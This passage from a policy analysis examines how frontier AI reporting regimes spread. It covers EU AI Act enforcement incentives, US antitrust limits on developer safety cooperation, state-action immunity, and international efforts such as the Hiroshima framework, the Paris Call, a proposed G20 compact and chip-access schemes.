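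### What gives companies a reason to comply

Because the duties behind the EU code are compulsory, signing it is mostly a way to make compliance easier. The Commission says that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty, and UGGC Avocats reports that the Commission plans stricter checks on companies that do not sign. This selective incentive may explain why more of the large developers signed the code in full than one would expect from a purely voluntary pledge.

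Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum is €1.5 billion. If the company could save €30 million by leaving an awkward test result out of a report, a 2% chance of the maximum fine would cancel the expected gain. A real fine would probably be much smaller, so the chance of being fined would have to be higher to have the same effect.

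The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its willingness to fine an American company is less certain. When the EU fined Google €890 million under a different law, Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price", according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

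Laws can also fill gaps in companies' own policies. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents or dangerous capabilities. California's law has required it to report critical incidents since January 2026.

Developers have responded to overlapping laws by writing documents that address several at once. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework of February 2026 covers incident reporting under both California's law and the AI Act. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a similar purpose. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that the company explained in July how its practices fit the EU code. Companies have done this without any agreement among governments, and it matches the falling-cost version of the ten-party example.

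The drawback is that companies now have two sets of promises. Anthropic keeps its legal duties in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it can revise that policy at any time. California can fine a large developer for breaking the framework that the developer publishes under the state's law. A careful lawyer would therefore put as little as possible in the legal document and leave the ambitious goals in the voluntary one.

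Customers and insurers could also press developers to report. A government could refuse to buy from developers that do not report, but in the best-known case so far, a government used its buying power to oppose a developer's restrictions. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic lost the contract because it would not agree. An insurer of the kind Trout proposes could cover only developers that report.

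Some developers seem to care more about their reputation than others. Meta answered the Future of Life Institute's survey and rose from sixth to fourth in the institute's ranking, while xAI did not answer and fell from fourth to seventh. Public criticism will have the least effect on companies that do not mind a bad grade, and their reports may be the ones others most need.

### The antitrust objection

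An agreement among developers to slow down could be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as automatically illegal, including those competitors make solely to produce less. For others, they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

In his 12 September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei called on developers to slow down until safety research caught up. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes his three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as employees. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on limits, such as safety checks that a model must pass once it reaches a certain capability. Finally, the agreement would extend to other countries, including China. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately,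 since it requires no deal with a competitor. For the second, Amodei asked for government mediation or a waiver of antitrust rules. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a restriction on output, and that a safety motive would probably not be a valid defence. In a 1978 precedent, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that as a defence.

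Shared reporting is much easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement to restrict releases, because developers that publish test results in the same format can each still release whatever they like. In 2014 the federal antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking the law, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests this as a model for sharing AI threats and vulnerabilities. The agencies' statement does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Reports about past incidents are safer than reports about planned training runs, which could help rivals coordinate how fast they develop. Developers could avoid most of this risk by sending their plans to a government agency that keeps them confidential.

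People disagree about whether antitrust law needs to change. The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security.

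Officials from both parties are sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller companies also worry that an exemption would strengthen the largest ones. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

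Their suspicion has some basis, because if the largest developers write the safety test, they can write one that they already pass and a newcomer would fail. Kanter's argument is convincing for incident reports and common formats, and a developer that wanted only those could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. The argument is less convincing for a joint slowdown, where developers have the most to fear from acting alone and the law is most restrictive.

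### Whether a state could authorise cooperation

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that a state government can allow AI companies to coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law, so Congress would not need to act.

Federal courts have accepted arrangements of this kind since *Parker v. Brown* in 1943. California limited the supply of raisins to keep prices up, which would have been illegal if the growers had done it by themselves. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to a programme that the state had adopted and enforced, even though growers sold most of the crop outside California. Later cases held that private companies can rely on this protection only if the state clearly expresses a policy of replacing competition and its officials actively supervise what the companies do.

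Supervision is the harder condition to meet. A state could not just declare safety agreements legal, because its officials would have to examine the companies' actual decisions and be able to reject them. To supervise a joint limit on training, the state would need staff who could judge whether a model was dangerous enough to justify the limit, and few states have such staff. States might also free-ride by leaving another state to pay for supervision.

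The protection is also incomplete. It covers federal antitrust law but not the EU's competition rules, and other states could try to enforce their own laws. Congress could remove the protection, and developers might choose the state with the most lenient supervision.

Above all, allowing developers to cooperate does not oblige them to do so. A developer that preferred to keep racing could ignore the agreement, and Chinese companies would have little reason to join one supervised by an American state. For reporting, a state can more simply pass a law that requires it of each developer, as California, New York and Illinois have done. Developers then need no agreement with one another that antitrust law could forbid.

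## Observed adoption: national governments and international agreements

A state can regulate every developer that sells in its market, but it cannot make another government collect reports. A regime covering the United States, China and Europe would need governments to agree, and by December 2026 they had tried several ways to reach agreement.

| Agreement | What it asks for | How it takes effect | Who has joined | Who is missing |
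|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice of models above 10^25 FLOP, safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports | A majority vote binds every member country | All 27 EU countries | All other governments, though their developers must comply to sell in the EU |
| Council of Europe convention | National measures to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members | Signatories include the EU, Britain and the United States | China |
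| Hiroshima reporting framework | Answers to a standard questionnaire | Each organisation decides whether to answer | About 20 organisations in the first round | Chinese developers |
| Paris Call | Shared evaluation methods, published results, incident alerts, ways to interrupt models | Each party signs for itself | Six countries and ten companies | The United States, China, Google and Meta |

Only the EU's law can punish a developer for failing to report.

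### How the EU binds countries that disagree

The AI Act is a single law, but also a joint decision by 27 countries. Most EU laws need a "qualified majority" of governments, meaning at least 15 of the 27, with at least 65% of the EU's population between them. The elected European Parliament must also agree. A government that votes against the law must still apply it.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for the most general AI models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France was home to Mistral and Germany to Aleph Alpha, then two of Europe's best-known AI developers. The three countries had about 47% of the EU's population, well above the 35% needed to block the law, but a blocking minority must also include at least four countries, so they needed one more member state of any size.

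The negotiators compromised by reserving the heaviest duties for models above the compute threshold. In February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 countries endorsed the text, so no government was outvoted. The voting rule still mattered because it prevented a reluctant government from opting out. If each country had decided for itself, France could have stayed out and read the reports that other countries required. Instead, it bargained over the content, and all 27 countries took part with narrower duties than the Parliament had wanted.

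Governments also have little chance to free-ride on enforcement, because the European Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. By contrast, national regulators enforce the EU's data protection law, and critics have long accused Ireland's of going easy on the American technology companies based there. The Commission's AI Office has been able to fine developers since August 2026, but models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the law has not yet been fully tested.

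The Act uses a form of tacit acceptance for later changes to the compute threshold. The Commission proposes a new figure, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member governments object within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

EU members accepted majority voting by unanimous treaty, long before anyone had trained a frontier model, and it covers many subjects besides AI. A government that loses a vote on AI may win the next one on farming or trade, and it would have to give up the single market to escape the result. A new body that dealt only with AI could offer neither votes on other subjects nor a single market, which limits the EU's value as a model for a world regime. Britain left the EU in 2020, so the AI Act does not bind it, and its government tests frontier models only by agreement with the developers.

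### A treaty with a low threshold

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024. The first signatories included the United States, Britain, Israel, the EU, Norway, Iceland, Moldova, Andorra and San Marino. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It had not taken effect a year after opening for signature.

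The threshold can hardly explain the delay. Andorra, San Marino, Iceland, Moldova and Norway could have brought the treaty into force on their own, and none of them has a frontier developer. With so low a threshold, most governments also have no sense that their ratification matters, since only the fifth brings the treaty into force. Ratification has more likely been slow because it takes parliamentary time and changes little. Each party may choose how to apply the treaty's principles to private companies, and national security activities fall outside it.

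The convention requires governments to report to the other parties on how they are carrying out the treaty. It has no compute threshold and does not require developers to disclose test results or incidents, so it would not create a common frontier reporting regime even if every country ratified it.

### A common form that nobody has to fill in

The Hiroshima framework gives companies a common reporting form but doesn't require them to use it. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, drew up a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, when Japan chaired the group. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compares their policies, launched a questionnaire to accompany the code. Companies use it to describe how they identify risks, protect their models and handle incidents. The OECD publishes their answers without verifying them.

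About 20 organisations responded in the first round, in spring 2025. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but the largest group came from Japan and included Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank. Most of the Japanese companies were far from developing frontier models. Japan's government had sponsored the process, which gave them a reason to support it that was largely unrelated to the risks of their own models.

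Governments have been more willing to give public support. The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) describes a Hiroshima Friends Group of about 50 countries, which the United Arab Emirates joined in 2024. Member governments do not have to require anyone to complete the reporting form.

The framework has made some progress on the coordination problem. At an AI summit in Paris in early 2025, speakers including Cohere, a Canadian developer, complained that overlapping voluntary pledges produced extra work and patchy answers. MLex noted that the Hiroshima process was at least standardising the questions. This makes it easier to compare companies that answer, but it doesn't stop a company from giving vague answers or none at all, and some experts at the summit thought only legislation would solve that.

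### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Emmanuel Macron, the French president, brought together about 50 people, most of them by video link, to discuss the risks of advanced AI. According to dpa-AFX's *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen*, the leaders of eight other countries took part: Britain, Canada, Norway, the Netherlands, Finland, Japan, Bahrain and Sierra Leone. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and officials from the UN and the OECD also joined.

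The meeting ended with a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it. Ten companies also signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Four research and campaign groups signed too, including LawZero, the safety organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio (the full list is in Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle*, 2026).

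Britain, Japan, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* mistakenly counts Japan among the supporters.

Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents the declaration as a continuation of earlier efforts, including the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments. Under the promises reported in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), governments, developers and researchers will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. They will publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in one public repository. They will also improve early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and consider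 a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

Developers also promised to tell the public about their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, help qualified outside experts evaluate the models, strengthen internal oversight and have a way to interrupt a model's operation. The last promise resembles the "kill switch" in the California bill that Newsom vetoed. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

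Of the four usual kinds of frontier report, all but training compute appear here in some form. The public repository would be a real advance, since neither the EU nor California makes developers publish test results in a shared format. But the French government's announcement set no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out. CeSIA, a French safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he objected to nothing in the text but that such promises fail unless regulators follow them up.

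### What the open form did

Only six governments signed the Paris Call, even though anyone can sign it at any time and no signatory's promise depends on another's. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 29 signatories to the 2023 Bletchley Park declaration, 11 to the 2024 Seoul declaration and 61 to the declaration from the Paris summit of February 2025. The Paris summit declaration was very short and mainly promoted access to AI. The 2026 Paris Call asks for more and was signed by about a tenth as many governments, which is broadly consistent with Finus's model of modest targets.

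That comparison is unfair to Macron, though. The 2025 text came out of a large public summit, whereas only nine national leaders, including Macron, took part in the 2026 meeting, and six of them signed.

Britain and Japan lost nothing by staying out, because they took part in the discussion, will be able to read the public repository and can sign at any time. A participation threshold might have made them feel that their signatures mattered. But a threshold that counted only governments with frontier developers would have required the United States to sign, and the Call would still not be in effect. Without a threshold, OpenAI and Anthropic made their promises the same day.

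The Call could give outsiders a stronger reason to join if its incident alerts went only to members, as they do in the Frontier Model Forum. Governments that collect incident reports would then be sharing information that is not public. However, a warning might not reach a non-member country that needed it.

Britain and Japan did not sign, but that does not make them free-riders. Each has a government institute that studies the safety of AI models, and Britain's is among the largest in the world. Bahrain signed, but it has no frontier developer to regulate. If the public good is evidence about risk, Britain has supplied much more of it than most of the signatories. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical exchanges but said that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. This is an objection to a common rule, which she could sincerely hold while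 Japan contributed its full share of the research.

A company's decision to sign also depended little on whether its own government signed. Eight of the ten companies that signed are based in countries that did not: four in the United States and one each in Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain. Only Cohere and Mistral are based in countries that signed.

Google and Meta are harder to explain, because they accept some voluntary promises. On 29 September, six weeks before the Paris meeting, both joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI in signing a White House accord with President Trump. He called it "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. The accord relies mainly on the industry to regulate itself. Google and Meta may have preferred an agreement endorsed by their own president, or they may have disliked the Paris text's published results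 and outside experts. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both agreements, so it was evidently possible for an American company to do so.

### Why governments stay out

Governments that refuse to sign an agreement do not always want less regulation. CSIS reports that Britain and the United States both turned down the February 2025 declaration, which China signed, and that their reasons were almost opposite. A British spokesperson told the *Financial Times* that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough about national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment.

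Neither objection amounts to free-riding, though officials would not admit to that motive if they had it. But the American position does fit the laboratory experiments' prediction that those who hold back will point to a particular outsider. Trump has made winning the AI race against China a national priority. If that is his real reason for holding back, China's participation would matter more to him than the wording of a declaration. China's signature in 2025 did not lead the United States to join, but that text required too little of China to reassure anyone.

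### Leaders and the countries they cannot bring in

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a leader who wants a common regime has to win over the US and Chinese governments or regulate their companies without them. Macron has done neither, although he got several American companies to sign. At least three of the six participating governments needed little persuading, since France, Finland and the Netherlands were already subject to the much stricter AI Act.

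Politicians get more credit for launching an agreement than for joining someone else's. This incentive works against a common regime and may also have produced more texts than were needed. On 21 September 2026, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, but France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, Macron had his own declaration. The guest list for his meeting included no official EU representatives, which led dpa-AFX to ask whether he was trying to bypass the EU. Macron's term ends in May 2027, so a successor will have to do most of the work.

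Britain will have a better forum in 2027, when it takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies that includes both the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit in the city on 27 and 28 November that year. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists what the compact should cover: humans must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI must benefit the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The requirements for developer openness, incident reporting and independent checks would make a fairly complete reporting regime if the G20 turned them into specific duties.

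Burnham has also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which will publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. For a government with no AI specialists, this help could remove a large part of the cost of adopting a regime, because it would not have to build a testing body from scratch. Moravcsik thought rich governments rarely need this kind of help from an outsider, but most G20 members have no comparable institute. Even the American institute gets only about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

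The G20 works by consensus, so any member can block a compact, including the United States. Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, will still be in office when the leaders meet in Manchester. Burnham can probably get him to sign a compact if it resembles the White House accord, with voluntary promises and no international body. The Trump administration would have to change its position to accept one with audits and deadlines. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham conceded the world could not wait for the summit before acting.

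António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set a similar deadline on 23 November 2026, when he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His term ends on 31 December 2026, nearly eleven months before that deadline. The UN has the widest membership of any forum but little power over the countries that matter most here. General Assembly resolutions on such subjects are not binding. The Security Council can bind countries, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The American delegation told the Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI.

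China has proposed an organisation instead of a declaration. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, and presented it partly as a way for developing countries to share in the benefits of AI. China is the only one of these sponsors that could bring in a large group of frontier developers by its own decision, because it can order Chinese companies to report. The United States is unlikely to join a body based in Shanghai while it treats AI as a race with China. Countries that want cheap access to AI have more reason to join, but few have frontier models to report on.

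None of these leaders has an obvious way to bring in both the United States and China. Trump and Xi Jinping could each commit their own country, but each would probably want to know first what the other was doing. The EU avoids this problem by regulating the companies, but its rules cover only developers that want European customers, and the American and Chinese governments don't receive copies of the confidential reports.

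### Making membership worth having

Some proposals try to create an incentive to join by reserving a benefit for members. In July 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the US government's role. Altman's plan includes a US-led forum that would share technology with those who follow its rules.

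The policy researcher Haydn Belfield made a more detailed proposal in 2025. Countries would pass their own laws for frontier AI, and an international agency would certify them, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Under a separate agreement, a country without a certified regime could not import advanced AI chips. As with the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, the pressure to join would grow as more countries joined.

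In the ten-party example, access to the technology must be worth more than 3.5 for a party to be better off adopting whatever the others do. The supplier gains only 1 from each extra adopter, so it will offer the technology for this purpose only if it loses less than 1 per recipient by sharing. Chips fit this condition better than the secrets behind a frontier model, because a chipmaker earns money on every sale, while a developer that shares its methods may lose its lead.

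However, a country that can already buy chips gains nothing from a promise to sell them. For that country, the scheme is a threat to stop selling, and the supplier would lose sales by carrying it out. Olson and Zeckhauser saw the same weakness in a large ally's threat to cut its own defence spending. A treaty can make the threat more believable by obliging every supplier to carry it out, which is possible because there are few suppliers. American companies design most of the leading chips, TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest features. The Netherlands therefore has more influence over frontier AI than its own developers would suggest, and it is the only signatory of the Paris Call with leverage over the chip supply.

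The United States has shown it will join an international agreement that protects something it values. On 16 November 2026, a week after the Paris meeting, it signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries. The National describes the declaration as a commitment to protect sensitive technology, supply chains and critical infrastructure for AI. It is not a reporting regime, but its members could later make reporting a condition of secure access to chips. Because countries already wanted to join this group, adding a reporting duty to it should be easier than adding benefits to a group that countries have no need to join.

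### Exclusion, sovereignty and relocation

A benefit is a poor incentive if the supplier might withdraw it. SecurityWeek reports that the US government's dispute with Anthropic, which had to withdraw two models in June 2026, deepened European distrust of American dominance in AI. In the ten-party example, suppose access is worth 4 to a party that adopts, so that it gains 0.5 overall if the access lasts. If the party sees more than a one-in-eight chance that the supplier will cut it off, it can expect to lose by adopting. An American forum would have to give its members some protection against decisions like the one in June, and a president who values his freedom to act may not want to offer it.

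Excluding countries also has drawbacks for the members. Poor countries could lose access to chips merely because they cannot afford a regulator. Britain's offer of expertise could help them, though less than the Montreal Protocol's fund helped its poorer members. Countries with more money might buy Chinese chips or build on Chinese models that anyone can download. The members would then learn nothing about AI development in the countries they had excluded. China itself has faced American restrictions on advanced chips since 2022, so a threat to withhold them would add little pressure. An offer to supply them might interest Beijing, but it would be very unpopular in Washington.

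The sovereignty objection is about who decides whether a country's law is good enough. In Altman's forum, the United States would presumably have the most influence, and other governments would be following rules that their voters could not change. Belfield's international agency is fairer in principle, though the countries that control the chips could still ignore its rulings. The EU already judges foreign laws this way when it decides whether a country protects personal data well enough for companies to send data there. Its highest court struck down the arrangement with the United States in 2015 and the replacement in 2020. Both times, companies had relied on an approval that turned out to be invalid. A country that lost its certificate for chips would face similar disruption, with much more at stake.

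Developers might also move to a country outside the regime. This is a serious worry if the regime relies only on where a company is based, but less so if it controls access to chips or customers. Under Belfield's plan, a company that moved to an uncertified country would have trouble getting hardware, and a company that left Europe would still have to follow the AI Act to sell there. It could, however, stop selling there. In 2024 Meta withheld a new version of its Llama model from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, and so gave up European customers for it. The threat of losing a product could be enough to stop a small country from passing a reporting law. The EU passed its law anyway, and most of the large American developers signed the accompanying code of practice.
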